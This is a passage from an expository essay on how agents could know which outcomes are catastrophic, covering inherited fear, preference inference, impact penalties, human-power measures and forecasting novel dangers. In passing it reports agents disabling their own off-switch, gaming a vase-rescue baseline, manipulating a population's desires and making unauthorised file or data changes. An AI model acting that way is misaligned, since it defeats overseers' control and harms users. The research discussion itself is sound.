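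Engineers have solved a similar problem by attaching an old cue to a new danger. Natural gas has no smell either, so suppliers add a sulphur compound that smells of rotten eggs or cabbage. Curtis and colleagues argue that people evolved to respond to warning "flags", such as the smell of rotting flesh, because pathogens are too small to see and dangerous to learn about by trial and error. The additive triggers a similar response to warn of a leak. Inherited disgust has the same limit as other inherited fears, since it responds to the flag and not the pathogen. Clear, odourless water can carry cholera without triggering it.

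### The smoke-detector principle

An animal can also be afraid too often. The American psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares defences such as fear to a smoke detector, which people set to go off when they burn toast because a missed fire would cost far more than a false alarm. If fleeing costs C and failing to flee from a real predator costs D, an animal that always escapes when it flees should do so whenever the probability of a predator, p, satisfies

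$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of energy by fleeing and 1,000 by being caught. It should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.1%. It hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, five of them made by predators. A selective animal flees only from the loud rustles, which include four made by predators and 100 harmless ones.

| Rule | Predators missed | False alarms | Correct responses | Total cost |
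|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 5,000 |
| Flee from loud rustles | 1 | 100 | 89.9% | 1,104 |
| Always flee | 0 | 995 | 0.5% | 1,000 |

The animal that always flees is wrong 995 times but still does best, so selection would favour it over the selective animal, which is right nine times out of ten. If the loss from each flight rises to 10 units, the selective animal does better, losing 2,040 units while the animal that always flees loses 10,000.

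The calculation shows why frequent false alarms don't prove that a fear is faulty, and how a good rule can become a bad one when the environment changes. If the predators disappear, the animal that always flees keeps losing 1,000 units with no benefit. Animals near tourist paths can suffer needless stress this way. Like a taste aversion, the mistake can last because the animal rarely tests it.

Oversensitivity to familiar signs of danger gives little protection against a danger that lacks them. An ordinary smoke detector goes off over burnt toast but does not detect carbon monoxide.

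### What selection needs to encode a danger

The cases above suggest three conditions for inherited fear, the first of which is repeated exposure to the danger. If a danger appears once in 10,000 generations, a wary variant gains almost no advantage from it, and the drawbacks of wariness may eliminate the variant between appearances. The island quolls became less wary in 13 years.

Some animals must also survive, and they must differ from the dead in a way their offspring can inherit. Suppose the difference between Martin's two groups of crayfish were inherited, and a pond held 990 naive animals and 10 wary ones, with no births. After one day at the survival rates he measured, about 149 naive and 4 or 5 wary animals would remain. After four such days, the expected share of wary animals would have risen from 1% to 45%, but only about one animal would be left. Births between attacks could save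 the population, but a danger that kills every member of a lineage leaves no descendants to inherit a fear of it.

A cue is useful only if it reliably accompanies the danger and appears early enough for the animal to act. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes a model by Dunlap and Stephens in which animals should evolve to use a cue when it is reliable and they would otherwise be unsure what to do. On an island that has never had predators, the best response is always to keep feeding, so the animals there have no use for signs of a predator and often ignore them. Slow environmental change favours fixed responses, while change within an animal's lifetime favours the ability to learn.

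Even when all three conditions hold, selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and those traits may not produce accurate beliefs or a comfortable life. Curtis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had not eaten for 15 hours showed less disgust at unpleasant food than people who had eaten. The food was no safer, but refusing it had become more harmful. A danger that kills people mainly in old age, as smoking often does, has little effect on how many children they have, so selection would be slow to produce a fear of it.

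Curtis and colleagues also discuss neuroticism, a tendency towards fear, sadness and guilt that is associated with a higher risk of depression. They suggest that it may have persisted because it kept people away from predators and accidents. If they are right, some people inherit more anxiety than is good for them because anxious ancestors were more likely to survive and have children.

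## Must one know human values to say what counts as a catastrophe?

Natural selection favoured the fears that left more descendants, whether or not they made anyone's life better. Any danger prior needs some such standard, because it combines a forecast of what an action will cause with a judgement of how bad that would be. For an action a with possible outcomes o,

$$\text{expected harm}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,H(o)$$

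where P(o | a) is the probability that a leads to o, and H(o) is how bad o is. Suppose a heater left on overnight has a 10% chance of starting a fire that does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. An agent that puts the chance at 1% calculates 1 unit. An agent that knows the true chance but counts a fire as only 10 units of harm also calculates 1, and both leave the heater on. Fire statistics would correct the chance. They would not correct the harm unless they also recorded how much people mind losing their homes.

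### One block of marble, four customers

A robot can leave a block of marble alone, carve it into a statue or cut it into floor tiles, and it can never turn a statue or tiles back into a block. This is a complete forecast of what the robot's actions lead to. The table adds the reward per step that each of four customers would give for each state.

| Customer | Block | Statue | Tiles | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
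| Museum | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Cutting tiles |
| Builder | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Carving a statue |
| Dealer who can sell either | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Landowner who likes the block as it is | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both |

The robot predicts perfectly and still cannot identify the trap until it knows whom it is working for. Kosoy's definition of a safe action, from the work on delegation, depends on the reward in the same way:

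$$\mathcal{A}^0(s) = \arg\max_a \; \lim_{\gamma \to 1} Q(s,a,\gamma)$$

Q(s, a, γ) is the best average reward per step that the agent can still get after taking action a in state s. As γ approaches 1, the distant future counts for almost as much as the present. An action is safe if it keeps this long-run value at its maximum. For the museum, leaving the block alone is safe, because the robot can still carve it tomorrow. The definition is strict enough that cutting tiles would be unsafe even if the museum valued them at 0.99, since the robot could never recover the last 0.01.

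In Kosoy's theorem, every hypothesis on the agent's list has the same reward function. The agent can learn from its mentor that a chisel may crack the marble, but the reward function must already assign less reward to a cracked statue.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people dread

A rule such as "do nothing irreversible" would avoid the need for H, but almost every act is irreversible in some way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither robot can undo the damage, but only the broken vase is a problem. Surgeons permanently remove organs, and demolition crews flatten buildings, because somebody wants them to.

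Perhaps an agent could learn H by watching people. The robot in the boiler room did so when it inferred danger from the caretaker's refusal to open a valve. It assumed that she would usually open a harmless valve when doing so was useful. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

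They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. At least three explanations fit the caretaker:

- She wants to avoid burns, and she chooses well.
- She wants to be burned, and she always chooses the worst action for her purposes.
- She wants nothing, and she acts from fixed habits.

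All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Whatever policy an agent follows on this evidence alone, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the explanation that the caretaker wants to be burned and keeps failing. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The "fixed habits" explanation consists of that program and almost nothing else. The "wants to be burned" explanation is the sensible one with two signs reversed, which takes a few extra instructions.

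Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than "fixed habits", because it has to specify her biases. In one experiment they cite, an irrelevant number, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of what people want would have to include such details. The rest of the argument, like the universal prior, depends on a reasonable choice of programming language.

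Asking people what they want does not escape the theorem, since speech is behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both, though the two wants are exact opposites. Reading her thoughts would show which she has, but only to an observer who already knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob.

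The theorem applies to a learner that has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity. People judge one another's wants and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation. A learner therefore needs some knowledge about values beyond what behaviour and simplicity provide, but the theorem does not establish that an agent needs much of it to avoid disasters. The assumption that people rarely want to be scalded is very small, and it is enough to rule out the second caretaker.

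### Harms that spoil almost any plan

The museum and the builder disagree about marble, but neither wants the workshop to burn down with people inside. Dying or losing everything prevents people from pursuing most of what they want, whatever that is. This suggests protecting people's options without finding out what they would do with them.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) applies the idea to an agent whose designers may have given it the wrong reward. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers can correct the reward and lose little. If the robot breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. Breaking the equipment also reduces the robot's ability to make many kinds of product. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

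Krakovna and colleagues had already proposed a penalty based on the states an agent can still reach. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times the penalty, which is

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

Here s is the present state, s′ is the baseline, S is the set of all states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. This penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss of access across all states. Suppose a room has 100 possible arrangements, all within reach. If pushing a box to the right puts 5 of them out of reach, and pushing it into a corner puts 60 out of reach, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.60. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives both moves the maximum penalty of 1, and gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

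The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested it on small grids:

- With the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because an eaten dish makes the starting state unreachable.
- With the state that would have followed if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, at least when the measure penalised the rescue.
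- Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and predicting what would follow in each case, avoided both problems.

Attainable utility preservation, the measure of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. Its reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

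where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, on which the agent could score 10, 8 and 6 if it did nothing. If smashing a machine changes these scores to 10, 2 and 2, the total change is 10 out of 24. With λ at 0.67, which Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.28, so a shortcut through the machine that earns an extra 0.1 is not worth taking.

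The penalty counts increases in the agent's scores as well as decreases, to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch raises all its scores. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from doing this. Turner and colleagues compared the methods on five grids.

| What the agent should not do | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
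|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bump into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disable its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals contained no information about crates or people, and as few as five were enough in the crate test. This is good evidence that options for different goals tend to rise and fall together, at least on a small grid. The comparison with relative reachability is less informative because that method used an older baseline and counted only losses. They expect that it would pass all five tests with their design choices. Their own agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid, and a version without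 the model did not leave the off-switch alone.

### Where values come back in

Both methods still contain judgements about what matters. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β on each grid and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see, so they knew which side effects were bad when they tuned the penalty. They note that people care about access to some states much more than others, and suggest adding a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback.

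Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that every impact penalty needs some notion of which effects are bad. A robot's movements may change next month's weather, which matters only if the change is harmful, such as a hurricane. A penalty based only on the size of the change would apply to harmless changes too. If the penalty is strong, the robot does nothing, and if it is weak, the robot may cause the hurricane. A robot that predicted better would be even less able to act, because it would foresee more trivial consequences.

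Doing nothing is not always a harmless baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a winding road would get no penalty for spilling its passenger's coffee, because the coffee would have spilled anyway in the crash if the car had done nothing. An agent should also sometimes undo the effects of its own actions. For example, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind does not knock over a vase. Under the step-by-step baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing it doesn't reduce the penalty.

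Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible outside toy problems. Later work extended attainable utility preservation to somewhat more complex environments, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments.

Recent work mostly uses the idea as part of a larger method. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of the penalty among several objectives that rank above the agent's task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and strengthen the penalty after each bad outcome. This controls the average rate of bad outcomes over a long run, which is useful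 for mistakes people can survive, but strengthening the penalty after a first catastrophe is too late to prevent it.

### Counting people's options

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Relative reachability likewise counts only the states that the agent can reach. The people around the agent may have different options. If a robot locks every door and keeps the keys, it can still go everywhere it could before, but the people without keys cannot.

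Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose rewarding an AI system for the options it leaves to people. Their robot does not try to find out what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person h might have, and estimates the probability V that she would achieve each goal g if she tried. Her power in state s is

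$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

With ζ set to 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a power of 0, because 4 × (1/2)² is 1. Reliable choices therefore count for more. The robot then combines everyone's power in a way that gives the most weight to those who have the least.

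That last step is an ethical principle, which Heitzig and Potham openly take from welfare economics. The result also depends on which possible goals are listed. If the list distinguishes fifty flavours of ice cream but has only one entry for "free to leave the country", a robot could make up for a closed border by offering more flavours. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), keeps the aim of avoiding questions of meaning by counting any conditions a person might want, but somebody still has to decide how finely to divide those conditions.

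### A short list

A designer without a complete account of human values could still write down a few harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as killing, maiming, enslaving and destroying what people live on. The mother-child paper describes a proposal of this kind by Bajgar and Horenovsky. They want capable systems to learn to recognise when a planned action risks violating someone's negative human rights (rights not to have certain things done to them), and then not to take that action. No other goal should be able to overrule this check.

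A list of harms is much shorter than a list of dangers, because many causes lead to the same harm. Carbon monoxide surprised people who already knew that suffocation was bad. A better theory of value would not have saved them, because they didn't know the gas could suffocate them. A designer who lists "death" as a harm therefore doesn't need a new value judgment for each future poison, but someone still has to predict which substances will kill.

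But agreeing that death is bad does not settle how much risk of death to accept. A surgeon may take a 1% risk of killing a patient to remove a tumour, while a system that refused every such risk would let the patient die of the disease. People also disagree about assisted dying and about refusing treatment on religious grounds. These disputes are about borderline cases, but other outcomes may be missing from the list entirely, and three cases show how much that matters.

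### A deleted backup

An agent told to free disk space deletes a company's backup. It is easy to predict that the files will be gone, but whether this is a disaster depends on whether they were the only copy of the accounts or an old copy that the law required the company to erase.

Relative reachability does badly here if the agent's description of the world records only what is on the disk. Deleting a gigabyte of accounts then puts as many states out of reach as deleting a gigabyte of temporary files, so the penalties are the same. Attainable utility preservation would protect the accounts if an auxiliary goal, such as "prepare last year's tax return", needed them, but somebody would have to think of that goal. The rule "Do not destroy other people's property" belongs on most short lists and comes closer, but it would also stop the agent from deleting the temporary files.

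The missing information is small, and the owner has it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for failures of this sort in programming agents, which may finish a harmless task but delete unrelated files or corrupt data along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks to 11 models and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% in tasks built around an ambiguity and averaged 8.4% in the others. This suggests that the models often went wrong because they did not know what the user meant, which they could have learned with one question, and an agent needs no theory of value to ask before it deletes something.

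### A drained wetland

Suppose a company sends machines to drain a wetland and plant wheat, and everyone agrees that this will bring more food, fewer birds, fewer mosquitoes and slightly higher floods in a town downstream. The farmers, the birdwatchers and the townspeople can still disagree about whether the result is a catastrophe.

An impact measure would discourage the drainage, but largely because it favours whatever already exists and doesn't penalise doing nothing. The reasoning, as Lindner and colleagues explain it, is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so large changes are usually for the worse. That is sensible for a living room but much less convincing for a marsh that spreads malaria, and malaria was one reason governments used to drain marshes. Attainable utility preservation would even count the new wheat fields as a cost, since it penalises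 gains in what the agent can do as well as losses. Weights on the states would correct this, but whoever set the weights would then be settling the dispute.

A short list of catastrophes covers the flood if it could drown somebody, but not the birds. Even if the agent knew exactly what everyone involved wants, it could still have no single answer, because they want different things. People settle such conflicts through law, compensation and votes, and the agent would need to know whose decision it was.

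### A population made content

Suppose an AI system gradually persuades a whole population to want only what it provides. Nobody dies or suffers, and everyone reports being happy. Most people who could see this coming would call it a catastrophe, but hardly anyone would afterwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a simple version, in which an agent can leave people alone or make them pursue a new desire. If it makes them pursue the new desire, two explanations fit everything they do afterwards. Either they now want the new thing and pursue it well, or they still want what they wanted before and the agent has made them bad at getting it. An agent that is uncertain which is true may have a reason to interfere. Suppose the best life people can have by their original standards is worth 0.6. A new desire that is easy to satisfy completely is worth 1 by its own standard, but pursuing it leaves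 people at 0.45 by the old one. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the new desire would count, it values interfering at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.615. This is more than 0.6, so it interferes.

They suggest calling an action an override when it puts people in a situation where they do very badly by their original reward function. This fits the case, but it also counts an agent's failure to make an imperfect person perfectly rational as an override. They concede that their mathematics does not yet include ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

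Measures of options detect part of the problem. Attainable utility preservation should penalise an agent that gains influence over a whole population, since the agent could then achieve far more of its auxiliary goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure does not rise just because people are happy, and it falls if they lose the ability to do other things. But it adds up what people could achieve for every possible goal, regardless of which goals they hold, so the score would stay the same if the system changed only their desires and left their abilities intact.

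*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies how an adviser can take power from the person it advises. It uses the person's original wishes to measure the gap between what she could have attained at the start and what actually happens. By this standard, the contented population has lost a great deal.

The drawback is that original wishes override later ones. Children outgrow their wishes, and adults change their minds after reading a good book, so a designer would have to distinguish these changes from manipulation. A short list of harms could include "manipulation", but people who agree on the word disagree about whether it covers advertising, religious upbringing or a government health campaign. This case requires much more knowledge of values than the deleted backup did, and the usual remedy of asking people afterwards would give the wrong answer.

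## Who can foresee dangers that no human has met?

An agent that knew exactly which outcomes people dread would still have to predict which of its actions would cause them. The predictions that designers, mentors, writers and natural selection can supply are all based on past harm, or on theories built from it. The most capable agents are also the most likely to do things that have no precedent.

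### How capable agents leave human experience

A more capable agent can take actions that were previously impossible. Nobody in 1900 could split an atom or edit a gene, so a robot that had watched everyone alive then would have learned nothing about doing either safely. A mentor also lacks experience with new dangers. In a discussion of Kosoy's work on delegation, a reader objected that a mentor who behaves sensibly when left alone may not when an AI system is changing her surroundings. If the system is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and she doesn't understand reactors, what she does next is a poor guide to what is safe.

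Kosoy suggested that the mentor keep a diary of her reasoning, which the system would have to continue whenever it acted in her place. Since she would never build a reactor without an explanation of reactors in the diary, the system wouldn't either. The reader thought this was much the same as requiring the system to be transparent. The proposal also requires explanations that the mentor can follow, and these get harder to provide the further the system is ahead of her.

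Searching hard for the best plan also leads to unusual plans. Suppose the scores of possible plans follow a bell curve, and a person picks the best of ten plans while an agent picks the best of a million. The person's choice will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the agent's about 4.9. Only about one plan in 1.7 million scores that high. If people have tried 10,000 plans of this kind in all of history, the chance that any of them scored that high is about 0.6%.

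A search for a high score can push whatever the score leaves out to extremes, even though a high score isn't dangerous in itself. For example, a system told to cut heating bills might seal every gap in an old house. The draughts used to carry away the fumes from the stove, although nobody had planned it. The house would now be warm and cheap to heat, but its air might fill with carbon monoxide. The draughts, like the cleaner's routine with bleach and descaler, had protected people who didn't know they needed protection.

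In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. An unusual move in Go can at worst lose the game. Outside games, a model that did well in training may act unsafely, and AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists a change in the situations the model meets as one reason.

### Has humanity been lucky or careful?

People have often done things that nobody had done before, and humanity still exists. In a 2018 essay on her research programme, Kosoy asked how humanity has avoided traps. She compared a child to a learning algorithm that explores a great deal while trusting a parent to keep it out of danger. But that leaves the question of how the parents know what is dangerous. Earlier generations taught them, and evolution supplied some knowledge through their genes, but "somewhere this recursion must come to an end".

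Kosoy's tentative answer was that people live in a forgiving world and know it on some level. One person or a small group can hardly lead everybody into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same strange thing at once. The species carries on after an individual's fatal mistake, so each human life is roughly like one round of a game that restarts. Kosoy noted that this is not a reason for optimism about surviving AI, though she later called the remark very speculative.

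Another researcher disagreed in the comments, arguing that people avoid traps by thinking. The critic cited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer, and the avoidance of nuclear war. Nobody is born knowing about the ozone layer or could discover the problem alone in one lifetime. Avoiding the danger took scientific and political knowledge that many people had built up together.

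Kosoy replied that the CFC case is weak evidence, because the gases did not let a small group easily destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, governments acted only after some damage was apparent. The history partly supports both sides. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the chemical argument in 1974, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. But the worldwide agreement to limit them came in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that the theory had not predicted. Reasoning identified the danger early, but observation corrected the forecast and helped persuade governments, which could not happen with a danger that struck all at once.

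They also disagreed about evolution. Kosoy asked why no gene sequence had destroyed all life on Earth in billions of years, and the best answer Kosoy could think of was that large-scale destruction is hard. The critic pointed out that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99% of humans died would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild. Life as a whole can continue after losing a species, so its survival doesn't show that any particular species is safe. Life as a whole has also had near-disasters. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time.

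The critic and Kosoy disagreed less about nuclear war than it first seemed. The critic said that fully exploring the present stage of history would mean starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that she meant the opposite, because people already know enough from earlier stages to see that nuclear war is a bad idea. She wanted to describe the kind of world in which people consistently learn about a trap before they reach it.

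### Learning in safe stages

Kosoy sketched the condition for such a world with a series of learners, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the one before. They could be evolution, then humanity, then a small group of people, and perhaps then a very capable AI system. Let εᵢ be the rate at which learner Aᵢ falls into traps, given everything that the earlier learners observed, and let Tᵢ be the time for which it runs before the next one starts. The world is favourable if every εᵢ is small and

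$$\varepsilon_i\,T_i \ll 1 \quad \text{for every stage } i$$

The first learner must be fairly safe without any preparation, but each later one needs to be safe only after the earlier learners have gathered their observations.

Suppose the first learner falls into a trap about once in a million years and runs for 10,000 years, for a total risk of about 1%. If its observations bring the next learner's rate down to one in 10,000 years, that learner can run for a century at the same total risk. But the first learner must also run long enough to learn what the next one needs to know, and the next one may arrive before then. If the only warning of some danger appears once in 200,000 years, a stage of 10,000 years will probably miss it.

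Kosoy herself had doubts about the idea. The assumption that people will always know enough by the time they face a danger is about the whole prior, not any particular environment, and it may amount to little more than assuming that the agent's problem is learnable.

She also tried building the optimism into the prior. If ξ₀(μ) is the weight that an ordinary universal prior gives to environment μ, the new weight would be

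$$\xi(\mu) \;\propto\; \xi_0(\mu)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta \cdot \text{regret}(\mu)\big)$$

where regret(μ) is how much the agent would lose in μ by following the policy that suits ξ instead of the best one for μ. The policy that suits ξ includes some random error, while the best one for μ does not, and β sets the strength of the optimism. ξ appears on both sides, so the weights and the policy have to be found together. With β at 10, an environment where the agent would lose half of the possible value gets less than 1% of the weight of an equally simple one where it would lose nothing.

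The critic called this a hack, like assuming that things magically end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. That seems right about safety, since an agent's belief that the world is forgiving doesn't make it any less dangerous.

The critic suggested more specific reasons why people can avoid many traps. Physical laws are the same everywhere, local actions mostly have local effects, most effects fade, and small things are often good models of large ones, so an engineer can test a small bridge before building a large one. Kosoy agreed these were reasonable, and noted that several of them together amount to the claim that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power" to it. A very capable agent may well apply too much.

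In a later note, Kosoy describes a more cautious way of learning in stages, which she calls an expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that would be safe if the hypothesis were true. The agent starts with only the actions on every list, observes the results, and drops any hypotheses they contradict. More actions may then be on all the remaining lists.

A robot beside a frozen lake considers three hypotheses: the ice will hold it everywhere, only within 50 metres of the shore, or only within 10. Walking within 10 metres is safe under all three. If the hypotheses predict different thicknesses there, the robot can drill to find out which is true, and perhaps cross the lake. If they all predict the same ice near the shore, drilling teaches it nothing about the middle, and it has to stay within 10 metres of the shore. Kosoy shows that a computer could check in advance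 whether this method will work for a modest number of hypotheses, whereas checking whether a prior with traps is learnable at all is computationally intractable in general. But somebody still has to supply the lists of safe actions.

### Calculating a danger in advance

The critic's case for reasoning depends on how well people can predict a danger from theory alone. Kosoy's wider programme also relies on theory. She argues that making AI systems do what people want requires a rigorous mathematical theory, partly because people may get only one attempt and so have little evidence to test their assumptions. Her later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), still lists key problems that the programme is trying to solve. People have already had to predict dangers from theory in physics and biology.

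In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the burning could spread around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were greater at every temperature they considered.

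Their method suited the problem because, like a sound over-approximation, it didn't require the true rate of the nitrogen reaction, which they did not know. They could assume a generous rate and show that even this was not enough. They still acknowledged that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended more work.

Twelve years after Teller raised his question, American physicists got a related prediction wrong. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. The designers counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion, and assumed that the lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and neutrons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited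 islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died months later.

The bomb's designers were experienced and had already exploded a hydrogen device in 1952. They still treated the effect of an unfamiliar reaction as roughly zero, though nobody had shown that it was unimportant. In the atmospheric calculation, physicists had assumed a high value for the unknown quantity. The designers' mistake killed and injured people but did not threaten humanity, so physicists could learn about lithium-7 from it, whereas an error of that kind in the atmospheric calculation would have left nobody to correct it.

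In December 2024, 38 scientists made a different kind of forecast when they warned against creating mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from only one form and their DNA from only one form. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and some of the signatories had previously worked towards a whole mirror-image cell. The scientists thought such a cell was probably at least a decade away.

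The argument combines familiar facts. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, and enzymes that break down proteins work poorly on mirror-image ones. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria probably could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, so mirror bacteria could eat them. If such bacteria escaped and spread, they might meet little resistance when infecting people, animals and plants, and nobody would have a reliable way to remove them from the environment.

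The warning about mirror bacteria is the best evidence among these cases that people can foresee a novel danger. No mirror bacterium has ever existed, so no person or ancestor has met one, and the immune system may be as naive about it as island prey are about a new predator. The scientists worked from theory and from experiments with harmless mirror-image molecules. But they could not calculate the probability of a disaster, because nobody knows how well such bacteria would grow outside a laboratory. Releasing some to find out could cause the disaster they warned about.

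The warning led researchers to meet in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to consider which work should stop. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 warning did not object to them. Intermediate steps are harder to decide on. For example, a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help drug makers but also bring a complete mirror-image cell closer. Nobody had to meet the danger to forecast it, but experts had to look for it, and they started looking only after other scientists had begun work towards a mirror-image cell.

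### When the argument itself may be wrong

The Bravo physicists' prediction of the size of the explosion depended on an assumption that turned out to be false. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines what this kind of error means for very small probabilities. An expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe holds only if the calculation behind it is sound. The calculation may be unsound because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or somebody has made a mistake in the arithmetic.

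If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Suppose an expert argues that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is wrong, and a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of error then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the expert's figure. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000.

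| Stated risk | Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A better calculation of the stated risk makes almost no difference, as the second row shows. A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's assumptions. If each argument independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, both fail only one time in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But if both rely on the same assumption, and it has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the total risk is at least about one in ten million.

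Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and conclude that its risks are larger than the official estimates. The collider may still be safe, since a risk can be many times the official figure yet remain very small.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong, because people then have only their prior. The expert's calculation therefore makes the prior matter less, but people still need one. A low prior risk may be reasonable for a physics experiment that resembles many harmless ones, but it is much less clear what prior to use for a new self-reproducing organism, or for an AI system more capable than anything its designers have tested.

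### What a record of survival is worth

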